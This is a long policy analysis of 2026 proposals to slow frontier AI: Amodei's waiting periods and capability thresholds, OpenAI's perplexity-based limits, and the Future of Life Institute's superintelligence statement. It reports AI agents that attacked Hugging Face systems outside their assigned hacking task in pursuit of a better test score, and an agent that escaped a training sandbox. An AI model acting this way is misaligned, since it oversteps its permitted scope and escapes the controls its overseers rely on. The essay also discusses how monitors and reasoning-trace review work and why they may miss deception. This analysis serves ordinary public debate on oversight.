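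In this incident, a large group of agents broke rules to reach a goal, cooperated when they should have been separate, and got past a leading company's barriers. Before it, people who feared such behaviour had to argue mostly from theory and small experiments. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The pursuit of a better test score is enough to explain what the agents did, so the incident does not show that they wanted power. Their task was hacking, and they went wrong by attacking targets outside it. They were also internal agents in a test, which makes them weak evidence about products that the public uses. Alberto mentions another reading of this year's hacks, in which the companies were simply negligent. If so, better barriers might solve much of the problem without any slowdown, though building them would still take time.

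Amodei's forecast goes beyond what the incident showed, because it depends on capabilities continuing to rise quickly while alignment stays about as bad as it was in July. Whether alignment will stay that bad is uncertain. OpenAI's engineers have good reason to fix the faults they found, but they may be able to fix only this instance and not the underlying tendency.

Humans already review little of what AI agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Anthropic depends on AI to choose the 50 or so that reach a human, though these may be the right ones.

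### Slow adoption and concentrated control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI methods can improve quickly, but argue that the methods usually take decades to make much difference, because companies have to turn them into products and people have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them. On this view, society will have time to notice problems and adapt, and governments should make society more resilient instead of restricting who may build AI.

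This is a strong reply to predictions that AI will transform the economy within a couple of years, but a weaker one to Amodei's two concerns. Anthropic's index suggests that AI companies adopt their own tools in months, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger about what happens next, because even a brilliant AI researcher has to wait for factories, laboratory experiments and permits. Chan and colleagues concede that these delays might keep superhuman AI from speeding up technological progress very much.

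Yann LeCun, the third so-called godfather of AI alongside Hinton and Bengio, did not take part in their paper (HotNews.ro, *„Nașii AI" sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie" periculoasă*). He has argued for years that fears of an AI takeover are exaggerated, because intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The Hugging Face agents complicate his argument because they did harm without needing such a desire, although what they did was far from a takeover.

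LeCun also objects that strict safety rules would leave AI under the control of a few companies. Amodei's plan is open to this objection because he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the companies that would coordinate are already ahead. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to let somebody other than the leading companies set the limits. Governments could abuse that power too. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

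### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China could catch up. To reduce this risk, Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models from theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one.

The gap looks small in public comparisons of ordinary answers, but it could be much larger on long research tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, Alibaba's had 1,449 and DeepSeek's had 1,424. Anthropic's 54-point lead over Alibaba means that voters would prefer its model's answer about 58% of the time.

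Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone may download, are four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, so the estimate is a rough guide to China's lag. The true gap may be larger, because American companies delay releasing their newest models. Anthropic, for example, had finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

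If the American lead is four months, and American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept their present pace, the lead would last eight months. The Americans would make four months' worth of progress in that time, leaving four extra months for safety work. However they spread out the slowdown, they can't gain more time than their lead without losing it, so a four-month lead couldn't provide the year or two Amodei hopes for.

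This makes the race objection hard to dismiss, although the calculation treats China's pace as independent of America's. Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly, and tighter chip controls could lengthen America's lead. The objection also matters less to people who mainly fear losing control of AI, since an uncontrollable system would be about as dangerous whichever country built it.

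Lifland concludes that an adequate slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei, however, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in his follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

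Beijing's first reaction was hostile. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions made it easy to see the proposal that way.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In November The Indian Express still listed Trump among the opponents of a slowdown, along with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. His administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The companies can admit outside evaluators without Trump's help, but Amodei expects parts of a joint limit on speed to need government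 support.

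## Waiting periods and capability limits as ways to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked for limits on how fast AI may advance but gave no figures. On 30 November 2026 he published a more detailed plan, and within hours Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published theirs. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve.

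### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's law would cover only companies that build models at or near the frontier. It would have five parts, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
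2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
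5. An agency would set capability thresholds with safety and security requirements attached, and could block a model that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

The capability thresholds go further than the testing rule because they would let the agency block a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous, if it was too capable for its safeguards. Like the 2023 letter, they put the burden of proof on the developer. Amodei also suggests who could judge that proof, which the letter did not do. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, identifies his suggestion as CAISSI, the AI safety body at the US standards agency NIST.

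Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on compute, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them. The rule could be very strict or have almost no effect, depending on the values the agency chose.

thezvi supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write the requirement so that a reluctant company couldn't game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and has a separate policy of its own.

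### How the waiting period would work

Amodei thinks that full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, may soon be possible and that no company should attempt it. He uses the waiting period to separate it from routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

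The wait would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". For perhaps 60 to 90 days, nobody could use that model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei would probably allow narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety. During the wait, the company could still sell the model, and its researchers could keep developing the next one without AI help or with older models.

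Anthropic is trying a shorter waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents this as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, and admits that it falls far short of what he wants in law.

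A legislator would have to decide, among other details, which existing model a new one must surpass to trigger the waiting period. If it is the best model anywhere, a company in second place might never have to wait. If it is the company's own previous model, nearly every company would have to wait, but a company could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps.

The safety exemption is harder to define. Anthropic is reviewing its training data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models learn by trial and reward, to improve alignment. Removing a task that rewards cheating makes a model safer, but probably also better at the real task. A company could therefore honestly classify much useful capability research as safety work.

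Amodei seems to have known about this weakness. According to NDTV Profit's summary of his September essay, he thought limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier to get around than tests of how a model behaves.

### How much time the waits would add

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated how much delay Anthropic's 14-day waits would cause. He assumed that AI will become unstoppable after six more generations of models and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits would then postpone that point by 84 days. On the same assumptions, the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by 360 to 540 days.

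These are upper limits, because research would continue during a wait, only without the extra speed from the new model. Suppose the new model would make research twice as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company gets as much done as it would have in 30 days with the new model, so the wait delays it by 30 days. If the new model would make research only 25% faster, the same wait delays it by 12 days. In general, a wait of W days delays research by W × (1 − 1/s) days, where s is how many times faster the new model would make research.

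| Wait for each model | Most it could add over six generations | If each new model doubles research speed | If each new model adds 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 108 days |

A waiting period would therefore slow progress only slightly while AI just assists with research, but much more if AI did nearly all of it. Each new model might then be many times faster than the last, so the wait would delay the company by almost its full length. This suits Amodei's purpose, which is mainly to stop the loop of AI improving AI from running away.

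The delay could be even smaller than the last two columns suggest. A company could use a wait to run training it had already planned. It could also design experiments for the new model in advance and start them all the day the wait ended. There may also be fewer than six generations to go, and Häggström himself thinks six could be a gross overestimate. With two generations, even 90-day waits would add at most 180 days.

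In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Anthropic's 14-day wait could not provide that much time, and waits of 60 or 90 days could do so only if research almost stopped during them or the agency extended them.

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken the September essay as an offer to slow down to 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. He wants the car to stop. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, also thinks slowing down is not enough, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

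This is a serious objection to the waiting period, which, unless the agency extends it, ends on a set date even if nobody has learned anything about the model. The objection is weaker against capability thresholds because they could hold a model back indefinitely.

Häggström also thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer waits now, whatever its rivals do, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. Amodei believes that a careful company improves the whole industry, especially when it is in the lead, because competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field. A long wait by Anthropic alone could make things worse if the copying matters more than the added speed, but Häggström is right if the added speed matters more. Amodei's evidence for the copying is his experience of recruiting, which is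 weak evidence for a decision with such high stakes.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* contains two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

Altman and Brockman would limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because they think people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building the most powerful systems. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would let society decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

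Their second principle closely resembles Amodei's capability thresholds. The proposals differ more over who would apply the rules:

| | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's capability thresholds | OpenAI's capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies could not do | Use a new model to build better ones | Train or use a model above a threshold | Go beyond a threshold |
| What would end the restriction | 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency extends it | Meeting the agency's safety and security requirements | Demonstrating sufficient safeguards |
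| Who would decide | Congress, then an agency | An agency | OpenAI does not say |
| Numbers proposed | 60 to 90 days | None | None |

Neither company says how much expert agreement it would take to raise a limit or let a model through. Amodei would leave that judgment to officials.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A capability limit needs a measure of capability. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki had argued for this measure a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

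To measure a model's perplexity, researchers give it text it has not seen and have it predict each token, or fragment of text, from the ones before. They record the probability it gave to each correct token. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If the probabilities for a three-token text were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. This means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

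OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the two models in the example score 1.39 and 0.69.

Small changes in a model's prediction score can accompany enormous changes in what it can do. Pachocki tested OpenAI's models on the company's own code, where a lower score is better. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in the field, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose only from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

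Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at perplexity scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. That uncertainty makes perplexity attractive as an early warning, because nobody has to guess which dangerous skill to test for. It also makes a limit hard to choose, since nobody knows which score is too low.

He admits that the perplexity score has weaknesses. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Companies use different training data and test texts, so their scores are hard to compare. The score also doesn't reflect later training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, so a company that had reached a perplexity limit could keep making its models much more capable without crossing it.

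The other weakness is that no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows what the best possible score is. If it is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would close half of the remaining gap, and a further fall of 0.04 would close half of what was left. Pachocki expects small gains near the best possible score to bring large leaps in intelligence, so a regulator who moved the limit in equal steps would allow increasingly large ones.

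PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers said a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as thezvi points out. A model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so it can get a worse score without being a worse model. Researchers can correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

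Perplexity is also a poor measure of intelligence "relative to people". Language models already predict text better than people do, so we cannot use the score to judge how far a model has surpassed us at anything else.

OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Developers currently rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki suggests that companies might have to invent a successor to this method before they go past the limit. Somebody would still have to judge whether the new method works, which is difficult because a monitor that misses deception produces much the same results as one checking a model that isn't deceptive.

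Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

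OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It suggested that the world could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year, and that an international authority should inspect the most powerful systems. The 2026 proposal adds a possible yardstick but no longer mentions an inspector.

### Slowdowns that companies have already tried

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's August article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

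In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Constantin reports that an agent had escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other computers. Altman and Brockman write that the pause had "a real competitive cost". They don't say how long it lasted or what had to improve before training resumed.

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei says he will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

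Anthropic is using the time to make the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) harder to steal and to improve alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to this work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also postponed the general release of some models until it is better at detecting misuse, as Business Today reports. Smaller research projects continue.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the time horizon METR measures doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic is giving up less growth than that because it has stopped only pretraining. Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement.

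In February Anthropic had dropped a much more demanding pledge from its safety policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By Amodei's account, no American company is usually far ahead, so the exception could apply most of the time.

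The old pledge set out in advance when Anthropic would have to stop. Anthropic chose the November delay itself and can end it when it likes. Amodei still says the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but he gives no test for judging this.

Anthropic slowed down in November although no pledge required it to, which its supporters can cite in its defense. Critics can also rightly say that it dropped its pledge when competition made the pledge inconvenient. Together, these facts support Amodei's view that safety should not depend on what each company decides.

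### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but they can't see when it starts training one, whether Anthropic's researchers obey the 14-day rule, or whether a delay was for safety or because the project was late. OpenAI's perplexity scores come from private code, so nobody else can verify them, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes.

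Embedded evaluators could close much of this gap. Amodei's September plan would give them access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and would let them publish their findings with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

An evaluator could check compliance with the 14-day rule by searching computer logs for capability research that used the new model. To check a perplexity limit, evaluators could test every company's models on the same secret text, which would also make the scores easier to compare. Neither check would require a company to publish its trade secrets.

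So far the evaluators depend on the companies that host them. For instance, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. thezvi argues that companies have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei's law would require every frontier company to give evaluators access, on the model of bank supervision. The evaluators could be government employees or work for organisations that the government licenses. AI companies could no longer send evaluators away when their questions became awkward, just as banks cannot send away their examiners.

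The existing national agreement is much weaker. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), also warned that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

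OpenAI's plan is open to the same criticism because it includes shared standards but no way to enforce them. Companies can agree on standards faster than Congress can pass a law, which is an advantage when models improve every few months. But Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and unless somebody checks compliance, they still won't know after everyone has signed.

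### Who would write the rules?

Some critics worry more about enforcement than about a lack of it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, thinks that companies with large legal teams would write the rules and use them to shut out newcomers. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could switch AI off.

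Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used to train today's largest models. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

A low compute threshold matters less if the law has a second test. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover developers above the compute threshold only if they also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up that met neither condition would be exempt however much compute it used. If Congress kept only the compute threshold, its critics would have a much better case.

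Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Amodei would make regulators follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, which would give companies some protection against arbitrary decisions. That process would not help much if the agency lacked the expertise to judge frontier models and borrowed its standards from the companies it regulated.

Anthropic's lobbying also gives critics a reason to be suspicious. In his essay, Amodei writes that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Diario TI, relaying TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive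 writes. Anthropic may have changed its mind between October and November, but the bills it circulates in Congress are better evidence than Amodei's essays of the rules it would accept.

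## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably. The decision would therefore depend on scientists and the public. Amodei would let officials decide when a powerful model may go ahead, and OpenAI has not said who should decide.

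### What the ban would cover

Companies could keep selling and improving AI that falls short of superintelligence. But the ban would apply to development as well as release, so a laboratory could not build a superintelligence even if it only studied it in isolation.

News reports such as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called the proposal a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed it, disagrees. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on how soon anyone could meet the demand. If it takes fifty years, the effect on companies will be the same as that of a ban.

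In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, another signatory, thezvi, interprets the ban as covering any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Nobody knows in advance which training run will create it, so a regulator would have to stop any run that might. If a 1% chance counts as substantial, the ban would start blocking runs several generations of models earlier than if the threshold is 30%.

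thezvi also argued that the ban would cost little for the next few years, since its loudest opponents thought superintelligence was further off than that. This was a good reply in October 2025, but it is getting weaker. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams. If he is right, a ban would stop work that companies are about to do.

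### Who signed

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch. The Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 by the end of the launch month. Its website showed 134,015 in both February and June 2026.

The signatories come from groups that seldom agree. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the Pope, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

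According to *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* (Stephen's Lighthouse), Leo Gao of OpenAI signed the letter, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the 2023 warning about extinction.

The list of signatories shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. It is weak evidence of scientific opinion, because anyone could sign and nobody counted the scientists who chose not to.

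### What would count as a scientific consensus

The statement does not specify which scientists must agree, and the choice could determine whether they do. Researchers at AI companies know the newest models best, but many of them own shares in their employers. People who work for safety nonprofits often took those jobs because they were already worried about AI. Limiting the group to the most eminent scientists would not produce agreement. In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards, while Yann LeCun blamed the recent incidents on engineering failures and did not sign (The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists*).

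The scientists would also have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, which is a stronger claim than that it *can* be. A researcher might believe that a careful team could build it safely in ten years and still expect a careless team to build it first. To agree that it will be built safely, she would have to judge how honest the companies are, how well they guard against theft, and how governments will behave under pressure, and computer scientists have no special expertise in any of these.

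The call requires that superintelligence be developed "controllably" as well as safely, so a benevolent system that nobody could switch off would not meet the condition. Altman and Brockman fear that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI.

The statement also doesn't say how much risk would be acceptable. Bengio and thezvi both signed it, but Bengio wants AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whereas thezvi would accept a very low but nonzero risk. Hinton thinks 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but adds that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right about that, scientists will struggle to agree that the risk has fallen below any threshold.

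Finally, someone has to decide what share of scientists counts as a "broad" consensus and announce when that share agrees. A president who wanted superintelligence could appoint a panel of scientists who wanted it too. An international panel would be harder to pack, but governments would first have to agree to obey it.

The blogger Scott Alexander defended leaving such details open. According to thezvi, he thought a vague statement could establish that many people care about the problem, and that others could then work out specific plans. That seems right for a petition, but a law would need to be specific.

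"Strong public buy-in" is just as vague. It could mean a majority of Americans in a poll or the consent of most countries. Companies would also try to win public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) so that people would let it be built.

A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the two conditions. Probably very few had met them before coming into use, but an accident with fire or a phone was never likely to kill everyone.

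### When the experts are divided

Suppose a government asks 100 experts whether a proposed system is safe enough to build. Forty-five say it is safe, 35 say it is dangerous, and 20 say they can't tell. The government defines a broad consensus as at least 80 experts giving the same answer.

| Rule | Agreement needed to change the default | Agreement found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban until experts agree that it is safe | 80 say "safe" | 45 | Nobody may build it |
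| Permit until experts agree that it is dangerous | 80 say "dangerous" | 35 | Anybody may build it |

The experts, their opinions and the definition of consensus are the same in both rows. The first rule forbids the system even though more experts consider it safe than dangerous, while the second allows it even though fewer than half consider it safe.

Undecided experts in effect vote for the default. If all 20 decided that the system was safe, the total would be 65, too few to lift the ban. If all 20 decided that it was dangerous, the total would be 55, too few to stop the company from building. With an 80% threshold and no undecided experts, the two rules give opposite results whenever between 21 and 79 experts think the system is safe. A majority threshold removes nearly all of this conflict when every expert takes a side, but it doesn't help here because neither side has 51 experts.

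The usual argument for starting with a ban is that a government can lift a mistaken ban but may get no chance to correct a mistaken permission. However, AI Impacts found that governments seldom lift bans completely. People who would have benefited from the technology may also die while they wait. A count of expert opinions cannot settle how to weigh those losses against the risk of extinction.

The default also determines who has to produce the evidence, and on this point the case for starting with a ban is stronger. Companies hold most of the relevant evidence, but a company that already has permission gains nothing by helping its critics. If it needed permission, it would have a reason to pay for safety research and show people the results.

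### Can anyone show safety without building the system?

The policy writer Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, attacked the conditions for lifting the ban. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said that humanity should never build superintelligence. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had assumed the condition was a compromise to please people like Ball.

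Ball's position has some merit. People can support a permanent ban without doing any experiments, but a conditional ban needs a research programme that could satisfy the condition. That programme would have to test systems fairly close to the banned one, because results from weaker models may not carry over. A superintelligence could have abilities that no weaker model has, and it might be better at recognising a test and behaving well until the test is over.

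One reply, which thezvi reports but doubts, is that developers can prove a system safe before building it. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most technologies. The statement asks for scientific consensus, not proof. Engineers agree that a bridge will stand before anyone drives across it because they understand steel and have a good theory of loads. Nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks, so the consensus could take decades, if it comes at all.

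Supporters of the ban argue for waiting because nobody should switch on a system if that is the only way to find out whether it will kill everyone. Critics think the same difficulty would make the ban permanent, though its supporters present it as temporary. The two sides could agree on every technical question and still disagree about whether going without superintelligence for a century would be a tragedy.

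### A veto for the minority

If lifting the ban requires 80 of 100 experts to agree, any 21 can keep it in force indefinitely, whether they have honest doubts or just dislike AI companies.

The opposite rule has the same problem. If development is legal until 80 of 100 experts call it dangerous, then 21 who deny the danger can keep it legal, and a large AI company could easily employ 21 experts. The objection therefore applies to any high threshold, whether for lifting a ban or imposing one.

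A government could weaken the veto by lifting the ban at two-thirds agreement, so that it would take 34 experts instead of 21 to keep the ban in place. It could also require dissenters to say what evidence would change their minds, which would give researchers a goal. But a lower threshold gives less protection against a confident majority that is wrong.

### Writing "superintelligence" into a law

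Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have tried to define superintelligence for their bill in Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill, included any AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have outlawed models already on sale. The wording was narrower when they introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Campaigners use other definitions, including the one in *Superintelligent AI*, on the website of the British nonprofit ControlAI.

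| Source | What counts as superintelligence | Problem for a court |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | A few remaining human skills might keep a dangerous system legal |
| The institute's press release | AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | The result depends on which tasks the court counts |
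| Early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Existing models might qualify |
| The bill as introduced | AI that exceeds humans across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Nobody can safely test the second part |
| ControlAI | AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation | Power depends partly on what people connect the AI to |

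Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Ball has a point, because an inspector can check a child's age before she starts work, but nobody can measure the abilities of a system that doesn't exist yet. A usable law would need a limit that can be checked earlier, such as a cap on training compute or a capability threshold set well below superintelligence. A wider safety margin would restrict more ordinary AI, including some of the medical and scientific tools that many signatories want to keep.

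Lawmakers could instead ban particular features. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which a coalition of campaign groups published in March 2026, rules out AI designed so that it can copy itself, improve itself autonomously or resist being shut down. Inspectors could test for these features more easily than for general intelligence, but a very capable system without any of them would still be legal.

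### Who would hold the power?

Ball also argued that a ban would fail without worldwide coordination, and that effective coordination would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed his criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

thezvi does not accept that these are the only choices, and reports a reply that countries already ban unsafe technologies without any central power. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, proposes one alternative. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, make agreements with others, and use their control over advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it.

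This avoids a world regulator but still concentrates power. A coalition that can "prevent and deter" development anywhere is powerful even without a central body, and countries outside it would have little say. Miotti also calls for credible deterrence, which requires some kind of threat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a complete stop, wrote in 2023 that governments should be prepared to destroy illegal data centres by air strike.

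An uncontrolled race could also concentrate power in whichever company or government won it. Alexander asked Ball why the outcome Ball feared from a ban would be worse than doing nothing. The answer depends largely on whether superintelligence is possible soon. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, says that it is not coming and that the danger is the people who control AI. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would give governments new powers of inspection without any benefit in return, and would do nothing about the surveillance and automated warfare that existing systems make possible.

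### Campaigns and bills

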